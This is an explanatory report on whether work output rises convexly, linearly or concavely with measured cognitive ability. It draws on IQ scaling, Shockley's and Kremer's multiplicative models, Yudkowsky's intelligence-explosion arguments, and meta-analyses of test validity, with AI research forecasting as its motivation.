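# Does output rise convexly with individual cognitive ability?

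## What it means for output to rise convexly with ability

People who score higher on tests of reasoning or mathematics tend to produce more at work. Economists, psychologists and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about the shape of that relationship. Suppose a researcher with an average test score writes eight good papers in a decade, and another in the same field, who scores one standard deviation above average, writes twelve. If a third, who scores two standard deviations above average, writes eighteen, the relationship is convex, because the second step in ability adds six papers and the first added four. If the third writes sixteen, the relationship is linear, and if only fourteen, it is concave.

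### Ability scores

In this report, an ability score is a person's result on a test of reasoning or mathematics, usually stated relative to other people. The usual unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Publishers of modern IQ tests convert raw marks to scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, so an IQ of 115 is one SD above average. About one person in six scores above 115, one in 44 above 130, and one in 740 above 145.

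Some writers measure ability in percentiles, the share of people who score below a given person, rather than in SDs. The two units are easy to confuse, and doing so changes the apparent shape of the curve. The step from 100 to 115 covers 34 percentile points, the step from 115 to 130 about 14, and the step from 130 to 145 only two. A graph of output against percentiles will therefore bend sharply upward near its right-hand edge even if output rises by the same amount with every SD. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours suggests in *How much do people differ in productivity?* that moving from the 80th percentile of fit for a field like research to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. If fit follows a bell curve, that whole move is less than one SD, which implies a very steep curve for fit, though fit covers more than a test score.

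Tests of different skills can share a single score because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in children's school marks in 1904, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* ranks it among the most replicated findings in psychology. Researchers summarise the pattern with one statistical quantity, the general factor or g. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) compare three explanations of g. Spearman's was that one underlying capacity contributes to performance on every test. The "sampling" explanation assumes no such capacity and holds that scores correlate because any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes. Van der Maas and colleagues favour building on "mutualism", in which abilities help one another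 to grow during childhood, as language and reasoning do. Their equations produce positive correlations even when the upper limits on a person's separate abilities are unrelated.

The simplest versions of mutualism and the single-capacity model predict exactly the same correlations, so test scores alone are not enough to choose between them, and all three explanations may be partly right. The shape of the curve is easier to interpret if g is a real quantity that ability scores measure, as a thermometer measures temperature. If the score instead summarizes many things, as a price index does, a step of one SD may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. How much the curve's shape depends on the scoring is also disputed.

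### Output and the four shapes

Output is what a person produces, measured in units such as papers, patents, working code or value added. It differs from pay, though pay is often all that researchers can observe. The choice of unit can determine the shape of the relationship between ability and output before anyone collects data. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a research review by Daniel and Todd, gives the example of a film website where users rate films from 1 to 10. That scale limits how far the best films can exceed the rest, whereas box-office takings have no upper limit.

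The table gives invented outputs, in papers per decade, for four possible curves.

| Ability score | Concave | Linear | Convex, with shrinking percentage gains | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| +1 SD | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| +2 SD | 14 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| +3 SD | 15 | 20 | 23 | 27 |

On the linear curve each step adds the same amount, four papers, which is what people usually mean by output rising "in proportion" to ability. Each step adds less than the one before on a concave curve, and more on a convex curve. The log-linear curve is a convex curve on which each step multiplies output by the same factor, here 1.5. It is called log-linear because the logarithm of output rises in a straight line. If *Y* is average output and *A* is ability in SDs, the linear curve is *Y* = *a* + *bA* and the log-linear curve is *Y* = *a* × *k*^*A*.

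All four curves agree at the average and at +1 SD, so a study that compares only ordinary people with moderately able ones cannot distinguish between the curves. They separate at scores that few people reach.

If each step up in ability raises output by the same percentage, the number of papers rises convexly. In the log-linear column, each step adds 50 percent, which is four papers on a base of eight, six on twelve, and nine on eighteen. Two people who agree on these figures can still describe the returns to ability differently, as constant in percentage terms or as increasing in papers.

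Much of the research on earnings reports results in percentages, so the confusion is common. In a chapter for the OECD, the economists Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz used a 2022–2023 survey of adults in 31 countries and economies to relate the logarithm of hourly wages to numeracy. With years of education and other traits held constant, wages were about 11 percent higher for each extra SD of numeracy. For someone starting at 20 euros an hour, three such steps would add 2.20, then 2.44, then 2.71 euros. This curve is slightly convex, ending at 27.35 euros, compared with 26.60 on a straight line. The result is not evidence that the true curve is log-linear, because a regression of log wages with one coefficient for numeracy yields a constant percentage whatever the true shape is. Lassébie and colleagues present the figure as an association, not as the effect of numeracy on wages.

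Percentages and absolute amounts can rank groups differently. Ruhm and co-authors found that women had higher relative earnings returns to test scores than men, but not higher absolute returns. For example, a 20 percent gain on a salary of 30,000 dollars and a 12 percent gain on 50,000 dollars are both 6,000 dollars. A statement about "returns to ability" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the unit.

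Forecasters of AI care about these differences in shape because they are modest within the human range but become very large beyond it. If small edges in ability bring large gains in output, a slightly better AI system could do much more research than its rivals, use the results to improve itself, and pull far ahead. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how quickly AI could take over AI research, includes runs in which progress keeps accelerating through better "research taste" alone, meaning skill in choosing research directions and experiments and in learning from the results. One of its milestones is a system whose lead over the best human researcher in an AI project is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. If the best researcher is three SD above the median, the system would be nine SD above it. Extending the invented table that far gives 44 papers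 on the linear curve and about 308 on the log-linear one, while the concave curve, if its steps keep halving, never passes 16. Nobody has observed a person at nine SD, so the forecast depends on which curve the forecaster chooses to extend. Pay may be a poor guide to that choice, since Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) warns that the gap in quality between top and ordinary researchers may be far smaller than the gap in their salaries.

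### A curve is not a distribution

Evidence about human output usually describes a distribution, as in "a few scientists get most of the citations", and is easily mistaken for evidence about the curve relating output to ability. "Convex" describes that curve, which the table shows as the average output of people at each ability score. People with the same score also differ in output: researchers at +1 SD may average twelve papers while one of them writes two and another forty. Both of these are distinct from the skew of output across the whole population, with all the scores combined. Statisticians call that distribution heavy-tailed when a few people account for a large share of the total.

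Output can have a heavy tail without rising convexly with ability. Lottery winnings are extremely heavy-tailed, but, as 80,000 Hours points out, every ticket had the same chance beforehand, so average winnings per ticket would be flat if plotted against ability. The same page gives a less extreme case, in which output is the sum of intelligence and luck, and luck has a heavy tail. Average output then rises in a straight line with intelligence, while the people at the very top are there mainly because of luck. A convex curve also need not produce much of a tail, as the 11 percent wage steps show.

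Even a very large collection of output data can't show how output changes with ability unless it also includes each person's ability score. *Cumulative Advantage* (Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2016) assembled 229 datasets with 633,876 observations of productivity, from fields including research, politics, sport and manufacturing, to study where heavy tails come from. Without ability scores, data of this kind can show only how output is distributed.

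Two skewed distributions come up constantly in this literature. The lognormal distribution is what results when many influences multiply. Suppose a researcher's output depends on choosing good problems, technical skill, persistence, clear writing and half a dozen other things, and that weakness in any of them drags down the whole. Someone 10 percent better than a colleague on each of ten such factors will produce about 2.6 times as much. If the factors were equal in weight and merely added up, the advantage would be 10 percent. *Socio-economic inequalities* (2014) derives the general result for a quantity that a random multiplier changes at every step:

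*x*(*t*+1) = *ε*(*t*) × *x*(*t*)

Taking logarithms turns the product of many multipliers into a sum, and the sum of many independent random influences tends towards a bell curve. So the logarithm of *x* follows a bell curve, and *x* has a long right tail.

In a power law, the number of people producing *n* items falls as a fixed power of *n*. If the power is two, for every 100 people with one paper there are 25 with two, four with five and one with ten. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law appears as a straight line. The physicist Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* compares heights with city sizes to show how widely quantities that follow a power law can range. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, but the largest American city had at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

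The lognormal and the power law can arise from similar processes. The economist David Champernowne showed that the multiplying process behind the lognormal produces a power law instead if there is a floor, such as a minimum income. *Analysis and application of multiplicative stochastic process with a sample-dependent lower bound* (2022) works through the same change and shows that the process settles into a power law when the lower bound is fixed. In real data the two distributions are hard to tell apart. Newman includes incomes and papers per scientist in a list of power laws, while 80,000 Hours, summarising Daniel and Todd's review, thinks the lognormal usually fits such data better. Fitting a line by eye or by the simplest statistical method doesn't help much. When Newman generated a million numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, a standard straight-line fit to the graph gave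 an exponent of 2.26.

Daniel and Todd therefore advise asking how heavy a distribution's tail is, for instance by measuring the top 1 percent's share of the total, rather than which family the distribution belongs to. That share is about 3.7 percent in jobs of medium complexity, such as cooking. Among scientists with long careers, it is about 4 percent for papers and 7 percent for citations. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, it is over 80 percent of market value. The figures for cooks and for papers are nearly the same, although the first comes from a bell curve and the second from a heavy-tailed distribution.

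Turning such shares into a curve of output against ability requires an assumption about luck and everything else that ability scores leave out. If scores follow a bell curve, output is log-linear in them and nothing else affects output, then output across the population is lognormal. A factor of 1.5 per SD, as in the table, would then give the top 1 percent only about 2.7 percent of the total. For the top 1 percent to have the 7 percent share seen in citations, each SD would have to multiply output by about 2.3. But other things do affect output. If citations keep the same lognormal distribution and ability scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the logarithm of a scientist's citations, the scores account for 9 percent of the variation in that logarithm, and the factor per SD drops from 2.3 to about 1.3.

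## The view that small gains in ability bring disproportionate gains in output

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted eugenics, gathered figures on papers and patents from Bell Laboratories and other research centres in the 1950s. A few researchers produced far more than the rest, and in 1957 he proposed a reason. According to *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, a post by an ecologist on the blog Dynamic Ecology, Shockley compared publishing a paper to clearing a series of hurdles. The researcher must find a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, have the determination to submit the paper, and persist with the changes a journal asks for. If *p*₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, *p*₂ the second, and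 so on, then

rate of output ∝ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈

Someone who is 25 percent better than a colleague at each of the eight will publish about six times as many papers (1.25⁸). Someone who is 50 percent better will publish about 26 times as many. The first 25 points of advantage therefore add about five times the colleague's output, and the next 25 add nearly twenty times.

Shockley concluded that laboratory managers should hire the very best researchers and pay their higher salaries, because the best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50 to 100 percent more than the average one while producing ten times as much.

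Because the model multiplies eight factors, it also produces a roughly lognormal distribution of output if the skills vary independently. In this model, very productive people are rare because few people are good at everything. A commenter on the post calculated that only about one researcher in 256 would be above average on all eight skills.

For output to rise convexly, one ability must also raise several of the skills together. Suppose each SD of ability adds 25 percent of the average level to every skill it affects. If it affects all eight, output goes from 1 to 6 to 26 over two SDs. If it affects three, output goes from 1 to 2.0 to 3.4, which is still convex but much less so. If it affects only one, output goes from 1 to 1.25 to 1.5, a straight line. A test of reasoning plausibly gives some indication of how well someone finds problems and recognises results. It less obviously predicts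 the determination to resubmit a rejected paper, and the ecologist points out that two of the eight hurdles are about coping with rejection.

The gains also have a ceiling, because nobody can clear a hurdle more than 100 percent of the time. A researcher who clears each hurdle 80 percent of the time finishes 17 percent of projects. Clearing every hurdle every time would multiply that researcher's output by about six.

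One severe weakness can cancel many strengths. A researcher who is 25 percent more likely than average to clear each of seven hurdles, but only a fifth as likely to clear the eighth, publishes slightly less than the average researcher. Several commenters noted that collaboration is the obvious remedy, since someone who writes badly can work with someone who writes well. One person's output then depends less on the product of their own abilities, because the team needs only one member who is good at each hurdle. But this doesn't necessarily make output more equal. One commenter suspected that researchers with the social skills to cover all their weaknesses would pull even further ahead. Others pointed out that early success attracts money and further success, which can also produce a lognormal distribution, so skewed publication counts are weak evidence for the hurdle explanation.

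### Chains of steps

The economist Michael Kremer applied the same multiplication to mistakes. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took his title from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of other components. He defined a worker's skill, *q*, as the share of a product's value that we should expect to survive that worker's task. A *q* of 0.95 could mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product, or a habit of always taking 5 percent off its value. Leaving out capital, the expected output of a process with *n* tasks is

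*E*(*y*) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ × *nB*

where *B* is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Kremer made two assumptions that matter a great deal here. Different workers make their mistakes independently, and quantity can't replace quality within a single chain, so two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks do not add up to one good one.

On a ten-step task, workers who get each step right 95 percent of the time complete the whole task correctly 60 percent of the time. Workers who get each step right 90 percent of the time do so 35 percent of the time, a ratio of 1.7. On a 50-step task, the success rates are 7.7 percent and 0.5 percent, a ratio of about 15.

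These ratios compare whole teams, or people who do every step themselves. If only one member of a team improves from 90 to 95 percent, output rises by 5.6 percent whether the chain has ten steps or 50. In Kremer's model, the steep returns to individuals come from matching good workers with each other. In a ten-step chain, one worker's improvement from 90 to 95 percent adds 3.2 percentage points to the success rate if the other nine are at 95 percent, but only 1.9 points if they are at 90. Firms with reliable staff will therefore outbid others for reliable recruits, and good workers end up together. They also get more equipment, because they waste less of it. If a third of income goes to capital, workers at 95 percent in a ten-step process earn about 2.25 times as much as workers at 90 percent under Kremer's wage equation.

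Kremer's evidence is a set of broad patterns that his model would account for. For example, secretaries earn more at investment banks than at retail banks, and incomes are skewed to the right. He accepts that each pattern could have other causes. His *q* also measures reliability rather than test scores, so the shape of the curve depends on how reliability rises with ability. Each extra SD of ability might, for instance, halve a worker's error rate.

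| Error rate per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 94% | 73% |

In the ten-step column, each improvement adds less than the one before. In the 50-step column, the curve is convex for the first three improvements and then begins to flatten. So the O-ring argument gives a convex curve mainly for long chains, and for people who are still quite likely to fail.

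### Checking and second attempts

The fifteenfold advantage may shrink, depending on what happens after a mistake. The next table gives the average number of steps a worker must perform to finish one 50-step job.

| After a mistake | Worker at 90% | Worker at 95% | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices until the end, and the whole job starts again | 9,700 | 650 | 15 times |
| The worker notices at once, but the whole job starts again | 1,930 | 240 | 8 times |
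| The worker notices at once and repeats only that step | 56 | 53 | 1.06 times |

When workers can catch errors immediately and redo a single step, output is nearly proportional to reliability. A checker has a similar effect. If a colleague fixes 90 percent of mistakes, the two workers finish 60 and 78 percent of their 50-step jobs, a ratio of 1.3. This assumes that the checker doesn't share the worker's misunderstandings, because checking adds little when both misunderstand the same point.

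Kremer himself considers a version in which workers inspect the product between stages. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of the figure, and Rembrandt would do the face and hands if the result was acceptable. In this version the best workers take the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most work. Inspection saves labour, but it also lets a team reserve its most able member for the steps that matter most, which keeps that person's contribution large.

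Using more workers can also help, provided they make separate attempts and somebody can recognise a success. If fifteen workers who get each step right 90 percent of the time each attempt the 50-step job alone, there is a 7.5 percent chance that at least one will finish it, about the same as for a single worker at 95 percent. Using fifteen workers this way is worthwhile if attempts cost almost nothing, but not if the workers are expensive. The O-ring arithmetic applies fully to work such as a shuttle launch, where no one can repeat a failed step. It applies much less to writing software with automatic tests, or to a proof that colleagues can check line by line.

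### Problems that some people cannot solve

Retrying doesn't help a person who could never succeed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Many people have tried and failed to understand it, and some probably never could. He imagines such a person, immortal and never bored, following written instructions to simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand. The pages would contain the answers, but the person still wouldn't understand linear algebra.

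For a single problem, a sharp ability threshold makes output jump once and then stay flat. Whether career output rises convexly with ability depends on how many problems there are at each level of difficulty and how much they are worth. If other people have already solved most of the easy ones, each further step in ability may open up more valuable work than the last. That is plausible in an old, crowded field, but checking it would require counting the unsolved problems, which seems hard to do.

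Most thresholds are probably softer than this. Suppose a problem requires performance three SDs above the average person's, and each person's performance varies between attempts with an SD equal to the SD between people. The average person then solves it on 0.1 percent of attempts, someone at +1 SD on 2 percent, at +2 on 16 percent, and at +3 on 50 percent, so each step in ability adds more than the last. With twenty independent attempts each, their chances of solving it rise to 3, 37, 97 and almost 100 percent. The largest gain now comes between +1 and +2 SD, and the step from +2 to +3 adds almost nothing.

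Good judgement can also shorten a search. If a proof takes ten steps and there are four plausible moves at each, there are about a million sequences to try. A mathematician who can immediately dismiss one bad move at each step has about 59,000 left, 18 times fewer, and one who can dismiss two has 1,024. Small improvements in judgement compound, as reliability does in Kremer's chains. However, a group can divide a search between its members, so eighteen people without the better judgement could keep up with the mathematician who dismisses one move per step, if they would recognise the right sequence when they reached it.

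Speed helps much less in a search like this. Working four times as fast lets a person look only one move deeper in the same time. Yudkowsky describes, but does not accept, a similar pessimistic argument that adding computing power to exponentially large searches brings only logarithmic returns. The same arithmetic therefore supports opposite views about ability, depending on whether being cleverer means searching the options faster or having fewer to search.

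### Human and chimpanzee brains

Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked to evolution for evidence about returns to intelligence, though his main question was how far an AI could get by improving itself. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, yet no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output. He concludes that adding more minds generally does less than making minds bigger or faster, and that improving their design does the most. For many intellectual problems, he thinks quadrupling the size of researchers' brains would probably help significantly more than quadrupling the number of researchers.

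His second piece of evidence is that human brains grew. The brain uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. If our ancestors had already been about as clever as was useful, more efficient thinking would have let evolution shrink the brain and save energy. Brains grew instead, so he infers that extra thinking was still useful enough to justify the energy it used. He also sees no sign in the fossil record that each further improvement took ten times as long as the one before.

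Brain volume is a poor measure of how much the two species differ in ability, as Yudkowsky agrees. He attributes most of the gap to better "algorithms", meaning the way brains process information, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size were enough. But nobody knows how much the algorithms improved, so the total difference in ability may have been enormous, even though a fourfold difference in size looks modest next to the difference in results. The same difficulty applies to the example of von Neumann. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann's brain can't have been even twice the average size, although his scientific productivity was far more than twice the average, and takes this to show mainly that factors other than size matter.

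Yudkowsky also sets out the best objection to his own argument. People landed on the Moon because a very large population could talk, write and build on what earlier generations knew. If language and abstract thought were thresholds that our ancestors crossed once, then most of the human advantage came from crossing them, and a somewhat cleverer mind need not gain a comparable advantage. Yudkowsky readily believes in such thresholds but doubts that a species as young as ours has crossed all the important ones. For example, people cannot copy skills directly between brains or rewrite how their own brains work.

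The reply's comparison of two species gives good reason to think that some differences in ability can't be made up for by having more individuals. But it provides only two points, and a curve of any shape can pass through two points. It gives little reason to expect that the step from an IQ of 115 to 130 adds less to output than the step from 130 to 145, since people at all three scores have language and can learn from one another.

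### Intelligence at the very top

In their book *Talent* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Daniel Gross claim that the very top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart, even when the field is not an intellectual one. Cowen restates the claim in *IQ matters more at the very top*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He linked it to a study of men's earnings in Finland and Norway. He gives his reason in another Marginal Revolution post, *In which sector are the top performers stupidest?* (2023). Basketball selects for height and modelling for looks, but many players are tall and many women are good-looking, so reaching the top also takes knowing how to practise and how to manage a career.

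Cowen and Gross think intelligence matters much less lower down. Arnold Kling's review of the book for Econlib quotes their warning that smart people "overrate the importance of smarts", and the blog Nintil quotes Cowen saying the same about hiring for most jobs. Their evidence includes a paper reporting that IQ typically explains less than 5 percent of the variation in job performance. Nintil objects that this figure comes from raw correlations, uncorrected for measurement problems, and cites a 2021 review that puts the correlation at 0.31, which would still explain only about 10 percent of the variation.

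Gross thinks investors overvalue intellect even in founders. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Gross and Tyler Talk Talent (Ep. 150)* (2022), he says that the biggest successes combine intellect with energy, but that if he had to choose he would take energy, because a founder needs "multiple shots on goal". This fits a model in which successes equal the number of attempts times the chance of success per attempt. Raising that chance from 5 to 10 percent adds, on average, 0.1 successes for someone who tries twice and 0.5 for someone who tries ten times. Among people with the same energy, though, success rises in a straight line with the chance per attempt. The curve bends upward if cleverer people also practise better and choose their attempts better, as Cowen's account of basketball players suggests, because intelligence would then raise more than one factor in the product.

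In the same conversation, Cowen said he had come to value IQ less after seeing a study of chief executives at top Swedish companies. He would have guessed their average IQ was around the 95th percentile, but it was at the 83rd.

High scores among top performers are compatible with a linear relationship between ability and output. "Most people at the top are very smart" describes the ability of people with high output, but convexity concerns how output changes as ability rises. If output rose linearly with test scores, both followed bell curves, and their correlation were only 0.3, the top one in a thousand people by output would still average about the 84th percentile of ability. If Swedish chief executives are about that select a group, a linear relationship would explain their scores as well as a convex one.

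## The view that output rises roughly in proportion to ability

Personnel psychologists, who study how employers choose and assess staff, usually treat the relationship between test scores and job performance as a straight line. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012), a study of personality and job performance, names two practices that rest on this assumption: hiring from the top of a list of scores downwards, and calculating in advance what a test is worth to an employer. Strictly, hiring from the top down makes sense for any curve that keeps rising. The calculation does need a straight line:

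average gain in output per hire = *r* × *SDp* × *z*

Here *r* is the correlation between test scores and output, *SDp* is the SD of output as a percentage of average output, and *z* is the average score of the people hired, in SDs above the average applicant. An employer who hires the top tenth of applicants has a *z* of about 1.75. If *r* is 0.3 and *SDp* is 32 percent, those hires will produce about 17 percent more than applicants picked at random. Each extra SD of ability adds *r* × *SDp* to output, so the slope of the line depends on both how widely output varies and how well scores predict it.

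### Looking for a bend

The study usually cited for a straight-line relationship is Coward and Sackett (1990), which examined ability tests and job performance. In *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, Gladstone and Barrett (2023) describe a meta-analysis from this line of work that pooled the results of many studies and found curved relationships in only 5 to 6 percent of them. Chance alone would produce about that many, because under the conventional statistical test one study in twenty will appear to show a curve even when every relationship is straight.

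A single study of this kind is a weak test. If output rose by 50 percent with each SD of ability, and scores had a correlation of 0.3 with output, a study of 200 workers would detect the curve only about a quarter of the time. But if most jobs had such a curve, about a quarter of the studies should have found one, so the pooled result is good evidence against curves that steep, at least in performance as these studies measured it. It is poor evidence against gentler curves, because a rise of 15 percent per SD would be detected in about 7 percent of studies, which is hard to distinguish from 5 or 6 percent.

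Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, used much larger samples. Their data came from four surveys that tested 48,558 people in their youth and followed them into later life: the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, the British Cohort Study and two American surveys of young people. For each outcome, including income, education and health, they compared how much of the variation between people a straight line and a curve explained (*R*²). The straight line explained between 0.2 and 25.6 percent on average, depending on the type of outcome. Allowing the line to bend added an average of 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all the bends were negligible by this measure or did not appear again in other surveys.

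An added *R*² of 0.001 sounds like nothing, but it can conceal a fairly steep curve. If scores follow a bell curve and output is log-linear, multiplying by *k* with each SD, then adding a squared term to a straight line raises the explained variance by

*R*² × (ln *k*)² / 2

where *R*² is what the straight line already explains. When ability explains little, a bend in its effect explains very little.

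Gladstone and Barrett compared the test scores of 5,858 members of the British Cohort Study at age 10 with their finances at 46. Savings averaged about £37,000, with an SD of £100,000, and had a correlation of 0.13 with ability. They rose exponentially with ability, but not after Gladstone and Barrett controlled for income. A log-linear curve that matches these figures multiplies savings by about 1.42 per SD of ability. People 3 SD above the mean in ability would then average about £100,000, compared with £76,000 on the best straight line. Yet adding a squared term to the straight line would raise the explained variance only from 0.017 to 0.018, the same tiny gain that Brown and colleagues found on average. Savings are not output, but the same arithmetic applies to any outcome that depends mostly on things other than ability.

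A bend that begins only at the very top is even harder to detect with a squared term. About 66 of the 48,558 people would have an IQ above 145. Suppose an outcome follows a straight line up to that point, and everyone above it scores 3.4 SDs higher than the line predicts. Even with such an enormous jump, a squared term would add only about 0.001 to the explained variance, because so few people are affected. Comparing those 66 people's average outcome with the line's prediction would be a much better test, and would reveal a jump as small as half an SD. Earnings registers that cover whole populations contain far more such people. *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings* similarly argues that earlier research on job performance was not sensitive enough to detect departures from a straight line at the top of the range.

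Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Does IQ predict outcomes only on the "left" side*, looked for a bend by splitting people into three groups, with IQs below 92, from 92 to 108, and above 108. The correlations between IQ and income were −0.04, 0.005 and 0.08, which faintly suggests an upward bend. The correlations between IQ and people's ratings of themselves as employees showed the opposite pattern, at 0.46, 0.05 and 0.04. Erceg and colleagues consider the differences between groups negligible except in these self-ratings. Careless answers might partly explain that exception, since people who click through a survey at random tend to score low on the test and are also less likely to rate themselves highly as employees.

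### How much workers' output varies

The variation in output between workers limits how much even a perfect hiring test could raise output. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) measured this variation in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*. For simpler jobs, they used counts of what machine operators, mail handlers, file clerks and proofreaders produced. They expressed the standard deviation as a percentage of average output so that they could compare jobs with different products.

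They made two corrections. A worker's output in one period partly reflects luck, which makes lasting differences between people look larger than they are. But firms turn away or dismiss many of the weakest workers, so the staff who remain vary less than the people who applied. After both corrections, the standard deviation of output was 19 percent of the average in low-complexity jobs, 32 percent in medium-complexity jobs and 48 percent in high-complexity jobs. It was considerably larger in sales jobs.

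| Complexity of job | Example | SD of output, as % of average | Output of the top 1 percent, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Mail carrier | 19 | 1.5 times |
| Medium | Cook | 32 | 1.9 times |
| High | Physician, attorney | 48 | 2.3 to 3 times |

The last column is calculated from the SDs, assuming in the first two rows that output follows a bell curve. Daniel and Todd note that Hunter and colleagues found that output did not follow a bell curve in the most complex jobs. For those jobs, the lower figure still assumes a bell curve, and the higher figure assumes a lognormal distribution with the same SD.

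The 3.7 percent share of output quoted earlier for the top 1 percent in jobs like cooking comes from Daniel and Todd, and it appears to be twice the correct figure of about 1.9 percent. A 3.7 percent share would mean that those workers averaged 3.7 times the normal output, but Daniel and Todd's own figures put even the best cook in 10,000 at only 2.2 times the median. Output is therefore much more equal in such jobs than in science, where the top 1 percent of scientists write about 4 percent of papers.

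These figures don't include ability scores, so they can't be used to test whether output rises in a straight line with ability, but they limit how steep the rise can be. If the relationship were a straight line and test scores predicted output perfectly, each standard deviation of ability would add 19, 32 or 48 percent of average output.

### Wechsler's range of human capacities

In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, examined how far people differ in capacities measured in natural units, such as centimetres or seconds. To exclude extreme cases, he ranked each thousand people and divided the measurement of the 999th by that of the second. The ratio for the height of 96,239 American soldiers was only 1.28, according to a 1936 review of his book, *The Range of Human Capacities*. He also had figures for tasks such as sorting cards,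 stringing discs and running 60 metres. He found that the higher measurement was generally no more than about two to three times the lower.

If output depended directly on one such capacity, nobody could be enormously more productive than anyone else. But output may depend on several capacities multiplied together, as in Shockley's model of publishing, and Wechsler's ratios limit only the individual capacities, not their product. Even in simple jobs, output seems to vary slightly more than his range allows. On a bell curve with an SD of 19 percent, the second most productive worker in a thousand would produce about 3.7 times as much as the second least productive.

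Wechsler included IQ among his capacities, which is harder to justify because IQ has no natural unit. On today's scale, people three SDs above and below average score 145 and 55, a ratio of 2.6. If the test's publisher set the average at 500 and the SD at 100, the same two people would score 800 and 200, a ratio of four. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, in Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, disagrees with Wechsler that intelligence is a capacity at all, in the sense that lung volume is.

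### How well tests predict job performance

The sceptical review *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* reports that hundreds of studies before the 1970s found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.3 between IQ tests and job performance. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, two of the psychologists who measured the spread of output, argued that errors in the data made the relationship look weaker than it was. Their corrections roughly doubled the correlation, and they reported a figure of 0.51 in a 1998 summary.

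One of the corrections is now disputed. If a firm hires only people with high scores, its employees' scores will vary little, and the correlation between scores and performance will be weaker among them than among applicants. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues accept the formula for correcting this but argue that researchers applied it to the wrong studies. Researchers estimated the size of the correction from studies that tested applicants before hiring, but about 80 percent of all the studies had tested existing employees. Firms had rarely chosen these employees by such a test, so their scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores. Without the excessive correction, the estimate fell to 0.31.

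The estimated correlation between cognitive ability and job performance has since fallen further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. Sackett and colleagues say one possible reason is that there are now fewer manufacturing jobs, and employers count teamwork and helpfulness, which ability tests predict less well, as part of performance.

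Defenders of the tests think the new estimates are too low. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects that Sackett and colleagues often did not correct for the narrower range of employees' scores and did not control for job complexity. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, a reply to other critics, endorses the correction where the necessary information exists, but points out that studies often don't report how the employees were originally selected. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues again supported the use of tests in hiring and admissions in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025).

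The next table shows the slope of the straight line as a percentage of average output for each of the three estimates, calculated by multiplying the estimate by the spread of output.

| Complexity of job | Slope if *r* = 0.51 | Slope if *r* = 0.31 | Slope if *r* = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Medium | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| High | 24% | 15% | 11% |

This is only a rough guide, because most of the correlations are with supervisors' ratings rather than counts of output. It also uses the same correlation for every kind of job, though Schmidt and Hunter found that tests predict performance better in complex jobs. Still, all the slopes are modest. With a slope of 15 percent per SD, someone at +3 SD would produce 1.45 times as much as a person of average ability if the relationship were linear, and 1.52 times as much if it were log-linear. In jobs like these, the two curves differ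 little within the human range.

### Ratings and capped jobs

Supervisors' ratings can rise linearly with ability even when output rises convexly. Suppose four researchers, each one SD above the last in ability, write 8, 12, 18 and 27 papers, and their supervisor gives an extra point for every 50 percent increase in output. The ratings might be 2, 3, 4 and 5, which form a straight line although the number of papers rises exponentially with ability. Many ordinary jobs also limit how much a worker can produce. A mail carrier can't deliver more letters than people have posted, and a fast worker on an assembly line has to wait for slower colleagues.

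Hunter and colleagues found modest differences between workers in simpler jobs even when they counted output instead of using ratings. That answers the complaint about ratings but not the one about capped jobs. The differences were larger in complex jobs, where workers often have more freedom over how much they produce, and output no longer fitted a bell curve.

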